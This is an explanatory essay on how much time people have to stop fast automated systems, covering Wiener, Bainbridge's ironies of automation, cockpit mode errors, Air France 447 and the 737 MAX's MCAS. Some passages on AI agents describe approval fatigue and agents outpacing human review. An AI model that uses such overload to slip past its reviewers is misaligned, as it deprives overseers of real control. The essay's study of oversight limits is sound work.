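# Human time to intervene in fast automated systems

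## Time available and time needed

Automated systems now fly aircraft, trade shares, run power plants and write software, and people usually remain responsible for stopping them when something goes wrong. Many of these systems act faster than a person can notice a fault, understand it, decide what to do and do it. Engineers, psychologists and lawmakers have mostly responded by keeping a person near the machine with the authority to step in. That person's ability to help depends first on how much time is available.

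The mathematician Norbert Wiener, who founded cybernetics (the study of control and communication in animals and machines), argued in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960) that because human action is so slow, "our effective control of our machines may be nullified". He was disputing a belief he found common among the public, that nothing comes out of a machine except what people put in, so people can always interrupt it and change its course. Wiener conceded that people may, in principle, come to understand any machine they make. But a machine that works faster than its makers can follow may finish its task long before they understand how it did so, and by then their criticism is useless. He gave the example of a driver whose car hits a wall before he can react to what he sees and stop.

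Arthur Samuel, an American computer scientist, replied in *Science* that September. In a passage that Today in Science History reproduces, he wrote that a machine "is not a genie", that it has no will, and that any intentions it seems to have are its programmer's. Even if Samuel was right, Wiener's point about timing still holds, because a program that follows its instructions exactly can do damage before the programmer sees that the instructions were wrong.

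The argument also applies to periods much longer than seconds. Wiener imagined a bottle factory running at maximum output, whose owner goes bankrupt with a huge stock of unsaleable bottles because he learns six months too late that he should have stopped production. Even six months was less time than the owner needed. Wiener thought the danger lay in coupling two controllers that work on very different time scales.

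### Comparing the two times

Two quantities make Wiener's argument precise. *Time available* runs from the first sign of trouble a person could notice to the last moment a response could take effect and still prevent the harm. *Time needed* is the time a person takes to notice the sign, understand it, decide on a response and carry it out, plus the time the system takes to respond. The *margin* is time available minus time needed. If the margin is negative, the person cannot prevent the harm, however able or diligent they are.

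Suppose an alarm sounds in a chemical plant 50 seconds before a tank overflows. The operator takes 40 seconds to look up, find the cause and press the button that shuts the inlet valve. He seems to have beaten the overflow by ten seconds. But the valve takes 20 seconds to close, so the time needed is 60 seconds, the margin is minus 10, and the tank overflows. (The valve's 20 seconds count toward time needed, so the clock for time available has to run until the overflow itself. Stopping it at the last useful press of the button would count those seconds twice.)

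Comparing the average response time with the deadline can badly mislead a designer, because response times are skewed. They can't fall below zero, but a few are very long. A lognormal distribution, in which the logarithm of the time follows a bell curve, has this shape. Suppose, as an invented example, that the median is 5 seconds and the standard deviation is 0.6 on the natural-log scale. About two thirds of responses then take between 2.7 and 9.1 seconds, and the mean is 5 × e^(0.6²/2), or about 6 seconds. That mean is well under a 10-second deadline, but about one response in eight would take longer than 10 seconds.

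A ten-second deadline is twice the median, which puts it only ln 2 / 0.6, or about 1.16, standard deviations above the middle of the bell curve. Some 12.4% of the curve lies beyond that point, so about one person in eight is late. To reduce this to one in a hundred, the designer would have to allow about 20 seconds. For one in a thousand, it is about 32 seconds, more than five times the mean.

By the same calculation, training that cut the median response time from 5 seconds to 4 would reduce failures from one in eight to about one in sixteen. Keeping the median at 5 seconds but narrowing the spread from 0.6 to 0.4 would reduce them to about one in twenty-four. Slow responses cause the failures, so speeding up people who were already in time gains little. Real deadlines also vary, which increases failures. If the time available also had a spread of 0.6, around a median of 10 seconds and independently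 of the person's response time, about one person in five would be late.

A person can also run out of time when no single deadline is short. Suppose a system sends a reviewer 120 requests for approval an hour, and a proper check takes 60 seconds. That leaves her 30 seconds per request, half the time she needs, even though none of the requests is urgent or especially hard. She can check every request half as carefully, check half and approve the rest unchecked, or check each one properly and let a queue build. The queue would reach 60 requests after the first hour and 480 after an eight-hour shift.

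Cutting the flow of requests to just under her capacity does not quite solve this, because requests arrive in bunches. If they arrive at random at an average of 54 an hour, the average wait before she starts on one is four and a half minutes, according to standard queueing theory. At 30 an hour, it is half a minute. So a reviewer who is busy nine tenths of the time will often be too late for a request that cannot wait five minutes, even though she keeps up on average.

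Designers of AI agents (programs that carry out many-step tasks on their own) face the same limit. *Agent-Native Applications* (2026) warns that review can get worse when requests for approval come too often or under time pressure, an effect other writers call approval fatigue. Systems with nearly equal accuracy can also need different amounts of review. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a measurement of two systems whose accuracy, working alone, differed by 0.3 points. To reach the same 76% reliability, one needed people to review 39.2% of its work and the other 29.6%. If each system produced 120 outputs an hour and each check took a minute, reviewers would spend 47 minutes of every hour on the first system and about 36 on the second. The first would need about a third more of the reviewers' time, which a comparison of accuracy alone would not show.

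### The person who watches

The plant operator and the reviewer both practice what engineers call supervisory control, in which a machine does the work while a person watches and steps in when necessary. *Research and Modeling of Supervisory Control Behavior* (Sheridan and Hennessy, 1984), the report of a US National Research Council workshop, traces the name to an analogy with the workplace. A supervisor gives general directives, and the staff turn them into detailed actions and report back in summary.

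Supervisory control has a strict sense and a broad one. In the strict sense, the computer closes a control loop by itself. It senses its surroundings, acts on them, senses the result and acts again, with only blanket authorization from a person who sets the starting conditions and makes occasional adjustments. In the broad sense, the computer may only translate, condensing a mass of data into a display or turning one command into many small control movements, without responding to new information on its own. The difference affects the time available to intervene, because a computer that closes its own loop can get far ahead of its supervisor. Yet the supervisor may not know which kind of computer she has, since she sees and acts through it either way.

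Sheridan and Hennessy describe the supervisor's work as a cycle of five steps: plan, instruct the computer, monitor it, intervene when necessary, and learn from the result. Their simplest example is an elevator operator who notices a passenger about to step in and presses the "door open" button. Every part of the time needed is short because the operator is already looking at the door, what she sees has one obvious meaning, and the door reverses at once. Intervention takes longer in most supervised systems. An account from the Human Factors and Ergonomics Society (HFES) lists the diagnosis of problems as a separate function between monitoring and intervening, and in a complicated failure diagnosis can take up most of the available time. The layered structure of such systems makes diagnosis harder. Sheridan and Hennessy point out that a supervisor can safely ignore the lower levels in normal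 running, but in an emergency the separation between levels makes it very difficult to work out what state the system is in.

At that moment the supervisor needs *situation awareness*, which is a grasp of what is happening, what it means and what will happen next. An operator may read a falling pressure correctly without realizing that it means a leak, or recognize the leak without foreseeing that a pump will fail in ten minutes. A person who has stopped following what the automation is doing is *out of the loop*, and so is slow to take over. A U.S. Air Force review of some four decades of experience lists this loss of awareness among the main difficulties of automation, along with the extra mental work of handling more complex equipment. *From Here to Autonomy* (2017) describes the conundrum that the more autonomy engineers add to a system, and the more reliable they make it, the less aware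 its operators become and the less likely they are to be able to take over.

Trust explains part of this. Sheridan and Hennessy note that an operator who distrusts the machine spends a great deal of time checking it, and past some point would be better off doing the job alone. Misplaced trust also wastes time, but later. In one experiment they describe, relatively inexperienced operators handed a task to a computer despite having evidence that they could do it better and faster themselves.

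If all this is right, the time a person needs to intervene depends on what they have been doing for the past hour and over the past few years.

### Bainbridge's ironies

In *Ironies of Automation*, Lisanne Bainbridge (1983), a psychologist at University College London, argued that automating the operator's work can increase the problems with the operator. The paper is mainly about process plants, with some examples from the flight deck. According to Strauch (2017), in a tribute with the same title, the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant had been followed by calls from managers, designers and regulators to remove human operators as a way of removing human error.

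She starts with the designer, who regards the operator as unreliable and automates as much of the job as possible. But the designer also makes mistakes, which cause further trouble. Some tasks stay with the operator only because the designer could not work out how to automate them. Once the routine work is automated, the operator has to watch for failures and take over in the rare, difficult moments when one occurs.

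Taking over requires skills that fade without practice. An experienced operator can move a process to a new level smoothly with very few actions, while an inexperienced one overshoots and makes the process swing around the target. Bainbridge argued that after a long period of watching, an experienced operator may have become an inexperienced one. He also takes over when something is probably already wrong, so he needs more skill and a lighter workload than usual. Knowledge fades too, since people recall best what they use often, and classroom teaching does not stick without practice. Bainbridge reported a concern that the automated plants of her day relied on the skills of people who had once run them by hand, and that later operators would not have those skills.

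Operators also need time to understand what the process is doing. Bainbridge observed that manual operators might come into the control room a quarter to half an hour before taking over, to get a feel for it. This gives a rough estimate of how long understanding takes for people who already know the plant, when nothing has gone wrong yet. An operator who has been out of the loop and must act quickly has to do without most of that time.

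Monitoring an automated system is no easier than taking over from it. Vigilance experiments have shown that even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a source where very little happens. An automatic alarm therefore has to do the monitoring, but then someone has to notice when the alarm fails. Requiring the operator to keep a log does not help much, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Monitoring also has a deeper problem, which led Bainbridge to call it "an impossible task". Engineers install the computer because it decides faster than a person and takes more factors into account, so no one can check its decisions as it makes them. The operator can at best judge whether the results look acceptable, and that judgment is of doubtful value if human judgment was too poor for the job in the first place.

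All of these steps lengthen the time needed. She also observed that an automatic controller can shorten the time available by hiding a developing fault. Because the controller corrects for disturbances, the readings stay normal while its corrections grow, and the trend shows only once it is beyond control. The fault may have been developing for an hour before the operator can notice it.

Her last irony is that the most successful automation, which hardly ever needs a person to intervene, may need the greatest spending on training, because its operators get no practice from the job. Simulators help, but nobody can program them with unforeseen faults.

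An early experiment by Wickens and Kessel, which Strauch cites, supports the argument. People detected failures better when they controlled a system by hand than when they monitored automation that controlled it. But Bainbridge herself reported more mixed results. In one pair of studies, performance was better with manual control on a single simple task, but better with the autopilot in the busier setting of a cockpit simulator. In another, pilots facing an aircraft emergency planned further ahead with the autopilot on, presumably because it gave them more time to think.

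More recent researchers have argued over a general version of the claim, which they call the lumberjack effect (the taller the tree, the harder it falls). It holds that a higher degree of automation improves performance while the automation works but worsens it when the automation fails, because people have lost situation awareness. The claim rests on a meta-analysis, a statistical pooling of earlier experiments. Jamieson and Skraaning (2020), in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, tested it with expert operators doing realistic tasks in a full-scope simulator and did not find the trade-off. Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues, in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, replied that the simulation and its measures were too weak a test to support such a strong conclusion. I think the evidence as a whole is still consistent with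 Bainbridge's mechanism, but it does not show that every added piece of automation makes experts perform worse in an emergency.

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, extend the argument to AI agents. They contend that long use of agents erodes the abilities people need to oversee them, while the agents produce plans, messages and actions faster than anyone can meaningfully review them. They cite experienced software developers who treat an agent's plan as a faithful guide to what it will do and assume that code is correct once it passes its tests. This is a position paper, and they describe the evidence on agents as still emerging.

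Bainbridge's advice depended on how quickly a failure develops. Where shutting down is simple and cheap, it should be automatic. Where the process can safely run for several minutes while the operator works out what is happening, a person can shut it down. For failures of intermediate speed, operators can gain time with responses they have practised until they need no thought, and the machine can take any actions the operator has no time for. For failures that unfold within a few seconds, she wanted a reliable automatic response, whatever the investment. She wrote that if engineers cannot provide one and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, they should not build the process.

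### Three ways to lose control

Lack of time is only one reason a person may fail to stop a machine. Wiener's driver has no time to act. Other people have time but do not understand what is happening. Wiener compared their condition to locomotor ataxia, a disorder in which a patient with sound muscles cannot stand because he cannot sense his body's position. Someone in this state may have a working off switch and not know when to use it. Still others understand the danger but have no working means of stopping the system, which is closer to paralysis. The sorcerer's apprentice, whom Wiener also mentions, knows that the broom is flooding the house but lacks the charm that would stop it.

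*Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) similarly distinguishes the overseer's capability, which includes skill, authority and situation awareness, from the feasibility of intervention, meaning whether any available action would address the risk. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) sets similar conditions for a real review, without which approval is largely a formality: the reviewer must have usable evidence, enough time to weigh it, the power to intervene and a way to change the result.

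The distinction matters because a remedy for one loss may do nothing for another. Ten more minutes would not help an operator whose stop button is disconnected, and a better button would not help her tell whether to press it. Lack of time and lack of understanding can be hard to tell apart, since most people would understand most failures eventually. A workable test is to ask whether extra time would have let the operator understand the failure. If she had the relevant facts in front of her and would have pieced them together in another five minutes, she lacked time. If the display never showed the fact that mattered, she lacked understanding, because studying it for longer would not have helped.

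Authority is easy to overlook because it isn't visible in the hardware. An operator who needs a manager's permission to shut down a plant can use the stop button only if the manager answers the phone. If the manager answers, the call counts toward the time needed. If not, the operator cannot stop the plant and is in the same position as the apprentice.

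## Airline cockpits: automation surprise and Air France 447

When Bainbridge wrote, airline pilots were already moving into the kind of job she described. In the 1980s manufacturers introduced the "glass cockpit", in which screens replaced most of the dials and a flight management system could fly a programmed route with little help from the crew. Earl Wiener, a human factors researcher (not the Norbert Wiener of the previous section), collected the questions pilots most often asked about these aircraft, and Woods and Sarter (1998), in *Learning from Automation Surprises and "Going Sour" Accidents*, added to his list. The list included "What is it doing now?", "Why did it do this?" and "How did I get into this mode?"

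Sarter, Woods and their colleague Charles Billings called the events that prompt these questions *automation surprises*. In an automation surprise, the automation does something its operator did not expect, or fails to do something the operator expected.

### Modes and mode errors

A mode is a setting that determines how the automation responds to pilot inputs and sensor readings. A *mode error* is an action that would be right in one mode but is taken while the automation is in another. *Cognitive Engineering in Aerospace Application* (Sarter and Woods, 1993) describes an airliner whose pilots entered a descent as either a vertical speed or an angle on the same display, where 2,500 feet per minute looked almost the same as 2.5 degrees. At 140 knots, a plausible approach speed, a 2.5-degree path loses about 620 feet per minute. A pilot who meant to enter the angle while the display was in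 vertical-speed mode would descend about four times as fast as intended.

Johnson and Pritchett (1995), in *Experimental Study of Vertical Flight Path Mode Awareness*, tested whether pilots would notice this confusion. Airline pilots flew simulated landing approaches in the angle mode, and during one approach an experimenter switched the aircraft to the vertical-speed mode. Ten of the 12 pilots did not notice the high rate of descent before the aircraft had strayed significantly from its path.

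The automation can also change mode without a direct command. A flight management system does so when it reaches a programmed target or has to keep the aircraft out of an unsafe condition. Sometimes a pilot's entry changes the mode as a side effect. Sarter and Woods describe how this contributed to the crash of an Airbus A320 at Bangalore in 1990. The pilot selected a lower altitude, and because the aircraft was within 200 feet of the altitude he had entered earlier, the selection engaged a mode called open descent. In that mode, the engines went to idle and the automation ignored programmed altitude limits. Without power, the aircraft could hold its speed only by descending steeply. The pilot probably did not expect a mode change, so he had little reason to look for one. The crew discovered what had happened ten seconds before impact, too late to recover with idling engines.

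### How a surprise develops

Woods and Sarter found that automation surprises are most likely when three conditions occur together: the automation acts without an immediately preceding instruction, the pilot doesn't fully understand how it works, and the cockpit gives weak feedback about what it is doing and will do next. A surprise begins with a wrong entry or an unnoticed mode change. Abbreviations on the main flight display, called flight mode annunciations, show the new mode, but a pilot who isn't expecting a change can easily miss them. The crew usually finds out when the aircraft does something odd, such as climbing through the altitude where it should have leveled off. By then they have lost some of the time they had to intervene.

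Incident reports confirm that crews often notice problems with automation late. Trippe and Mauro (2015), in *Understanding Automation Surprise*, analyzed 234 reports of surprises that US airline crews filed in 2012 with the confidential Aviation Safety Reporting System. In 64% of them, the aircraft's speed or position had changed substantially before the crew noticed. In 20%, air traffic controllers noticed the problem before the pilots or at the same moment. More than half of the surprises came during arrival and approach, when pilots are busiest and closest to the ground, and only 13% during cruise. Crews choose what to report, so these figures don't show how often surprises occur in ordinary flying.

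Of the 213 automation surprises with an identifiable cause, 66% began with a pilot's error in operating the system. In about half of those, the pilot was trying to carry out an instruction from air traffic control. A controller's late change of route forces the crew to reprogram the computer when they have the least time to check the entry.

### What pilots knew about the automation

Sarter and Woods tested pilots' understanding of cockpit automation in a simulator study published in 1994. Twenty airline pilots each flew an hour-long trip from Los Angeles to San Francisco in a Boeing 737-300 trainer. Fourteen had flown the aircraft in service and averaged about 1,000 hours in glass cockpits. The other six were finishing their training on it. An instructor acted as both the second pilot and air traffic control. The researchers built the flight around situations that had confused pilots in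 their earlier surveys and asked each pilot questions during quiet moments.

Most of the pilots handled routine tasks, such as changing the route, without difficulty. On seven other tasks, more than 14 of the 20 showed gaps in their knowledge. One of these tasks was abandoning a takeoff at 40 knots. At that speed the autothrottle, which controls engine power, is still moving the levers toward takeoff thrust, so if a pilot pulls them back without disconnecting it, they will move forward again. Sixteen pilots did not mention disconnecting the autothrottle when they described what they would do. One of the four who did mention it thought it was just standard procedure.

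The researchers also cut the radio signal that guides the aircraft to the runway. The signal's indicator vanished from the display, but some pilots who were looking straight at that display took several minutes to realize that anything was wrong. Sarter and Woods concluded that removing a symbol is a poor way to alert pilots to a fault.

Experienced pilots made fewer slips than trainees but had most of the same gaps in knowledge. Five of the six trainees, compared with two of the 14 experienced pilots, at least once entered new targets and forgot to engage the mode that would use them. On the seven hard tasks, the two groups did not differ much. The study measured knowledge better than speed because the researchers told the pilots not to hurry. The pilots also only described the abandoned takeoff, and in a real one, some might have felt the levers move and held them back.

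In *Understanding Pilots' Explanations of Automation Surprises*, Mauro, Loukopoulou and Trippe later found similar gaps when they asked 178 airline pilots to explain strange behavior by automation that was working properly. About 83% gave consistently acceptable explanations in the easiest case, where an aircraft overshoots the radio beam leading to the runway after a sharp turn, as it might with a pilot flying by hand. Only 21% could explain the hardest case, where an aircraft misses the altitude limits in a programmed descent because of calculations the pilot cannot see. Neither flying experience nor experience with automation predicted who would do well.

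*Team play with a powerful and independent agent* (Sarter and Woods, 2000) examined whether a newer design had solved the problem. Pilots flew a full-mission simulation of the Airbus A320, then one of the most advanced airliners. Mode errors and surprises still occurred. There also seemed to be more situations in which pilots could intervene late or not at all, possibly because the A320's systems acted more independently and affected one another more.

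Such surprises are common in ordinary flying and rarely do harm. *Models of Automation Surprise* (de Boer and Dekker, 2017) draws on a survey of 200 airline pilots in the Netherlands, first reported in *Automation surprise* (de Boer and Hurts). Pilots experienced about three surprises a year on average, or about one in every hundred flights at the sample's median of 28 flights a month. In 90% of the cases the aircraft did not enter an undesired state, and only one case led to damage.

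### Knowing a procedure and using it

A pilot who understands the aircraft may still respond badly to an unexpected event. *The Influence of Surprise on Upset Recovery Performance in Airline Pilots* (Landman, Groen and colleagues, 2017) distinguishes startle from surprise. Startle is a bodily response to something sudden and intense, such as a loud bang. Surprise is a response to a mismatch between what a person perceives and what they expected. To resolve the mismatch, the person has to replace one interpretation of events with another, which takes mental effort just when stress makes that effort harder.

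The researchers studied the reaction with aerodynamic stalls. A wing stalls when it meets the air at too steep an angle (the *angle of attack*) and loses lift, and the pilot recovers by lowering the nose. Twenty airline pilots first practiced recoveries in a simulator. Each then faced the same stall twice, once announced and once as a surprise, and half met the surprise first. For the surprise version, the researchers led the pilot to expect an exercise on spatial disorientation and asked him to look down at a sickness scale just as the stall began. A simulated tailwind then cut 75 knots from the airspeed in five seconds.

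The pilots had significantly more trouble following the recovery procedure when the stall surprised them. Distraction may explain some of this, since only the surprised pilots were looking away. But the experiment may also understate the effect, because all the pilots had practiced stalls shortly beforehand, unlike a crew on a night flight. Landman and colleagues summarize an earlier experiment by Casner, Geven and Williams, which also found that pilots responded more slowly to unexpected events and struggled to apply procedures they had learned.

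### Air France 447

On the evening of May 31, 2009, Air France flight 447 left Rio de Janeiro for Paris with 228 people on board. Shortly after 2:00 Universal Time the captain left the cockpit to rest, and two copilots continued in the Airbus A330 at 35,000 feet, through cloud and light turbulence. About ten minutes later the airspeed readings became inconsistent, probably because ice crystals had blocked the speed probes, and the autopilot disconnected. The BEA, France's air accident investigation bureau, reconstructed the rest of the flight in its 2012 final report, using recorders recovered from the seabed.

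| Time | Seconds after disconnection | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 2:10:05 | 0 | The autopilot disconnects, followed by the automatic thrust. The copilot in the right seat takes the controls and raises the nose. The stall warning sounds twice, briefly. |
| 2:10:16 | 11 | The other copilot says that they have lost the speeds. |
| 2:10:36 | 31 | The left speed display becomes correct again, at 223 knots. The aircraft has lost about 50 knots and is climbing. |
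| 2:10:51 | 46 | The stall warning starts to sound continuously. The pilot flying selects full thrust and raises the nose again. |
| 2:11:37 | 92 | The other copilot takes control. The pilot flying takes it back almost at once. |
| 2:11:42 | 97 | The captain returns. Seconds later the stall warning stops, after 54 seconds. The aircraft is falling at about 10,000 feet a minute. |
| About 2:12:17 | 132 | The pilot flying lowers the nose. The speeds become valid again and the stall warning restarts. |
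| 2:13:32 | 207 | The pilot flying remarks that they are about to reach 10,000 feet. |
| 2:14:17 | 252 | The ground-proximity warning sounds. |
| 2:14:28 | 263 | The recordings end. |

The loss of speed data need not have been dangerous. The left speed display was wrong for only 29 seconds, and an airliner in cruise will keep flying if the pilot leaves its pitch and power roughly where they were. But the pilot flying raised the nose to 11 degrees within about ten seconds, and the aircraft climbed at up to 7,000 feet a minute, losing speed. His colleague noticed the climb and asked him several times to descend. The pilot flying lowered the nose somewhat, but not enough to stop the climb, and then the stall warning began to sound continuously.

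The impact came 4 minutes and 23 seconds after the disconnection, but the crew had less time than that to save the aircraft. The BEA judged that by about 2:12, only an extremely purposeful crew with a good understanding of the situation might have recovered. That was a little over a minute after the continuous stall warning began. Pilot training and procedures assume that a crew will react to such a warning within a few seconds. The crew had about a minute longer than that, but none of the three pilots ever mentioned the warning.

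One reason may be that the stall warning stopped while the aircraft was deeply stalled, then started again when the pilot flying at last lowered the nose, which was the correct response. The warning depends on angle-of-attack readings, which the aircraft's computers reject when the measured speed falls below 60 knots. The crew had no instrument that showed the angle of attack directly, so they could not easily check whether the warning was right.

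The crew were also misled by the flight director, a pair of bars on the main display that guide the pilot's control inputs. The bars had disappeared, then came back four seconds before the continuous warning in a mode that called for a climb of 1,400 feet a minute. No one called out the mode. The BEA thought it likely that the pilot flying tried to follow the bars without noticing the mode change, perhaps believing that they would keep him at his cruising level. The airline's procedure for unreliable airspeed told crews to switch the flight director off, but this crew left it on.

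A third confusion concerned the flight controls. In their normal mode, the A330's computers prevent a stall even if the pilot pulls hard on the stick. The loss of speed data had switched the controls to an "alternate" mode without that protection. The other copilot read the change aloud, but the pilot flying may not have grasped it, and may have shared a common belief that the aircraft could not stall. If so, pulling back at full thrust was a mode error. He may also have taken the noise and shaking for signs of flying too fast, since he said he had the impression of speed and at one point reduced thrust. The BEA could only infer what the pilots believed from recordings of what they said and did.

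The crew mainly lacked an understanding of what was happening, and a few more minutes with the same displays would probably not have given them one. The best indication is that the captain, who had not been through the confusion of the first 97 seconds, did not identify the stall either when he returned 2 minutes and 46 seconds before impact. By then the stall warning was starting and stopping, and his colleagues could tell him only that they had lost control and tried everything. Lack of time still made things worse. The BEA noted that each passing second called for a firmer correction, and that the urgency kept the captain from asking how the situation had begun.

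### Pilot error or poor cooperation with the machine

One explanation of such failures focuses on the individual operator. In Parasuraman and Manzey's model, which de Boer and Dekker describe, an operator who has seen the automation work well for a long time comes to trust it too much. The operator becomes complacent or shows *automation bias*, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, and so loses track of the situation. On this view, the natural remedies are better training and discipline.

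Woods and Sarter instead see a breakdown in cooperation between people and machine. A mode error requires both a user who has lost track of the mode and a machine that treats the same input differently in different modes. They argue that investigators learn more by asking which features of design, training and organization lead capable people into the same mistakes than by blaming users or designers.

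De Boer and Dekker tested the two accounts against their survey. If pilots are surprised because they trust the automation too much, a surprise should shake that trust, and a colleague or an alarm should often catch the problem. But 59% of the pilots said their trust had not changed at all after their latest surprise, and 89% had noticed the problem themselves. Pilots named too much trust or complacency as a cause in only 38 of 180 events.

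These results favor the cooperation account, though less clearly than de Boer and Dekker suggest. Harmless surprises give pilots little reason to change their minds about the system. Pilots named a system malfunction as a cause in 63% of the events. De Boer and Dekker reason that aviation systems seldom malfunction, so they interpret these answers as a failure to understand the system. Their interpretation is plausible, but they could not check it with the survey.

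Stronger evidence that individual carelessness is a poor explanation is that 16 of 20 trained pilots left out the same step. The BEA also found that crews in earlier incidents involving unreliable airspeed had often doubted that the stall warning was relevant. The pilot's inputs did stall Air France 447, but his individual error does not explain why other crews had distrusted the same warning. An airline would need to know why they did to prevent the next accident.

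### Displays and training as remedies

The existing mode displays are weak protection. The BEA lists engaging the wrong mode and trouble reading the flight mode annunciations among the problems crews have in go-arounds, when they break off a landing and climb away. The Flight Safety Foundation reports that 60% of the 831 pilots who answered the accompanying survey had experienced difficulties with go-arounds, most often in managing the vertical flight path or the automation. Airlines commonly ask pilots to call mode changes aloud, but a pilot must first notice the change, and Woods and Sarter doubt that such instructions, or small adjustments to the annunciations, do much good.

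They would prefer displays that highlight changes and show what the automation will do next, in a form a pilot can take in at a glance. Adding more alarms could make things worse. On Air France 447, an altitude alert was already sounding when the stall warning began, and the BEA thought the noise might have kept the crew from recognizing the stall warning. Trippe and Mauro also recommend predictive displays, because in many of their cases the automation did what the pilot had mistakenly programmed it to do. The case for these displays rests on the failures of current ones, which show that pilots need something better but not that a predictive display would work.

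Woods and Sarter's model for a good display is the moving map, a widely used predictive display that shows the aircraft's position along its programmed route. But Trippe and Mauro's reports suggest that it leaves some course errors hard to see. Controllers noticed 63% of the course deviations in those reports before the crew did, compared with 12% of the deviations in vertical path, though the comparison is rough because controllers may watch courses more closely than descents. The map can show only the route in the computer, so if the pilot has entered the wrong one, the aircraft still appears to be on course. Controllers compare the aircraft's path with the instruction they gave, so a display that made the same comparison might reveal errors that the map doesn't.

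Pilots can also reduce surprises by using less of the automation. At low altitude, the experienced pilots in Sarter and Woods's 1994 study mostly chose simple modes that work toward one target and then need a new command. At higher altitudes, where they had more time, they programmed the computer. The simple modes are less convenient when workload is high, but they are easier to follow. Crews often don't need to turn everything off. In 55% of the surprises for which Trippe and Mauro could compare the level of automation before and after, the crew recovered with some automation still on.

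Training has to address both understanding and surprise. Mauro and colleagues propose that pilots learn, for each mode, what it controls, where it gets its data, what its target is and what it does on reaching that target. They found that experience did not predict understanding, which suggests that pilots will not learn this simply by flying. Since 2015, European and US regulators have recommended that airlines include unexpected events in training for stalls and other upsets. Landman and colleagues' experiment supports that advice indirectly, by showing that pilots' performance in an announced exercise overstates how well they will do without warning. It did not test whether practice with surprises improves later performance.

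Practicing an emergency in a simulator may do little to prepare pilots for a real one. All three Air France 447 pilots had practiced flying with unreliable airspeed in a simulator during the 2008–2009 training season. The two copilots had also trained for stalls, but only in basic training and in one or two early simulator sessions, at low altitude and when they expected the warning. The BEA observed that simulator sessions follow set scenarios, so trainees more or less know which failures are coming.

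## Boeing 737 MAX: the reaction time assumed in certification

The design of the Boeing 737 MAX, like the procedures behind Air France 447's stall warning, relied on crews reacting within seconds. Before an airliner can carry passengers, its manufacturer has to assess how dangerous each possible failure would be, which depends partly on how quickly pilots would respond. Boeing assumed that pilots would need only a few seconds to deal with a false activation of one piece of flight-control software. In October 2018 and March 2019, two MAX aircraft crashed after such activations, killing all 346 people on board.

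### How MCAS moved the nose

The MAX has larger engines than earlier 737s, and at a high angle of attack they tended to pitch the nose up. To make the aircraft handle like its predecessor, Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which moved the horizontal stabilizer, the small wing at the tail. Pilots adjust, or "trim", the stabilizer with a thumb switch so they don't have to keep pushing or pulling on the control column. If the angle of attack passed a threshold while a pilot was flying by hand with the flaps up, MCAS trimmed the nose down.

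MCAS read the angle of attack from only one of the aircraft's two sensors, so a single faulty sensor could set it off in normal flight. The pilot could interrupt it with the thumb switch, but MCAS started again if the reading was still high five seconds after the pilot released the switch. According to KNKT's *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019), the Indonesian transport safety committee's final report on the first crash, this logic was based on the assumption that pilots would always trim the aircraft fully back to balance. If they corrected it only partially, the next activation began with the aircraft already out of balance.

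MCAS moved the stabilizer 0.81 degrees in three seconds, or about 0.27 degrees a second. The original design allowed at most 0.6 degrees per activation, which would take just over two seconds. According to the US House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), Boeing raised the limit to 2.5 degrees in March 2016 because the aircraft was handling poorly near stalls at low speed. At the same rate, moving the stabilizer 2.5 degrees would take about nine seconds.

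The stabilizer can turn only 4.2 degrees nose-down from its zero position, so two uncorrected activations could move it to its limit. If it starts at zero and the pilot only taps the switch after the first activation, MCAS takes just over nine seconds to move the first 2.5 degrees, waits five seconds, and takes just over six more to move the remaining 1.7, for a total of about 21 seconds. A pilot who never touched the switch would have faced only one activation, because using the switch reset the system.

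MCAS also disabled a safeguard. If a 737's autopilot fails and trims the nose down, the pilot can normally stop the trim motor by pulling back on the column. Barshi, Degani and colleagues, in *Analyses of the Boeing 737MAX Accidents*, explain that Boeing had to switch this protection off while MCAS was active, because MCAS was meant to work exactly when a pilot was pulling back. Pulling back would therefore stop a faulty autopilot but not MCAS, and pilots could not tell which of them was moving the stabilizer, so an automation surprise was likely.

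### Where the few seconds came from

KNKT found that Boeing, following guidance from the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), assumed that a crew would respond correctly within three seconds. Other accounts give four seconds, which ThePrint breaks down into one second for pilots to recognize the failure and three more to react.

These figures have a basis in US certification rules, but not in measurements of airline crews facing this kind of failure. One regulation requires an airliner to remain controllable after the trim system has run for three seconds at its normal rate. FAA guidance on autopilot failures allows at least one second for the pilot to recognize the failure, then, in climb, cruise or descent, at least three more before the pilot starts to recover. Because these are minimum delays, a test that includes them can show that the aircraft is still recoverable after four seconds,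 but not that most pilots will have acted by then.

The assumption also determined how strictly Boeing had to examine MCAS. Because Boeing expected pilots to counter a false activation promptly, it classified the failure as "major", two steps below "catastrophic". Boeing therefore did not have to analyze the effects of a single faulty sensor, and it could rely on one sensor. The next class up, "hazardous", would have required that analysis and a failure probability below one in ten million, which generally means using two sensors. US certification relies on the crew to contain many failures, but the probability analysis leaves out human error, so Boeing in effect assumed that pilots would always respond correctly.

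Boeing had some evidence that pilots might react slowly. In 2012, a Boeing test pilot in a simulator took more than ten seconds to diagnose and respond to a false MCAS activation, and found the condition "catastrophic". CBS News reports that six internal documents recorded the result over several years, but the FAA and the airlines never learned of it. Fortune (2020) quotes a November 2012 email in which a Boeing employee wrote that "the reaction time was long". One test cannot show how often airline pilots would take that long, but a test pilot would usually know the aircraft better than they do. The test took place more than three years before Boeing quadrupled the limit on MCAS.

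Boeing's later simulator tests were easier than the real failure. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) explained in *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019) that Boeing made the stabilizer move without simulating the sensor fault that would cause it to move. The test pilots felt the nose drop and saw the trim wheel turn, but they had none of the alarms that a false angle reading sets off. The NTSB concluded that Boeing's assumptions did not adequately account for the effect of those alarms on pilots. A joint study by the FAA and industry had warned in 2002 that no method existed for estimating the probability of human error with a particular design.

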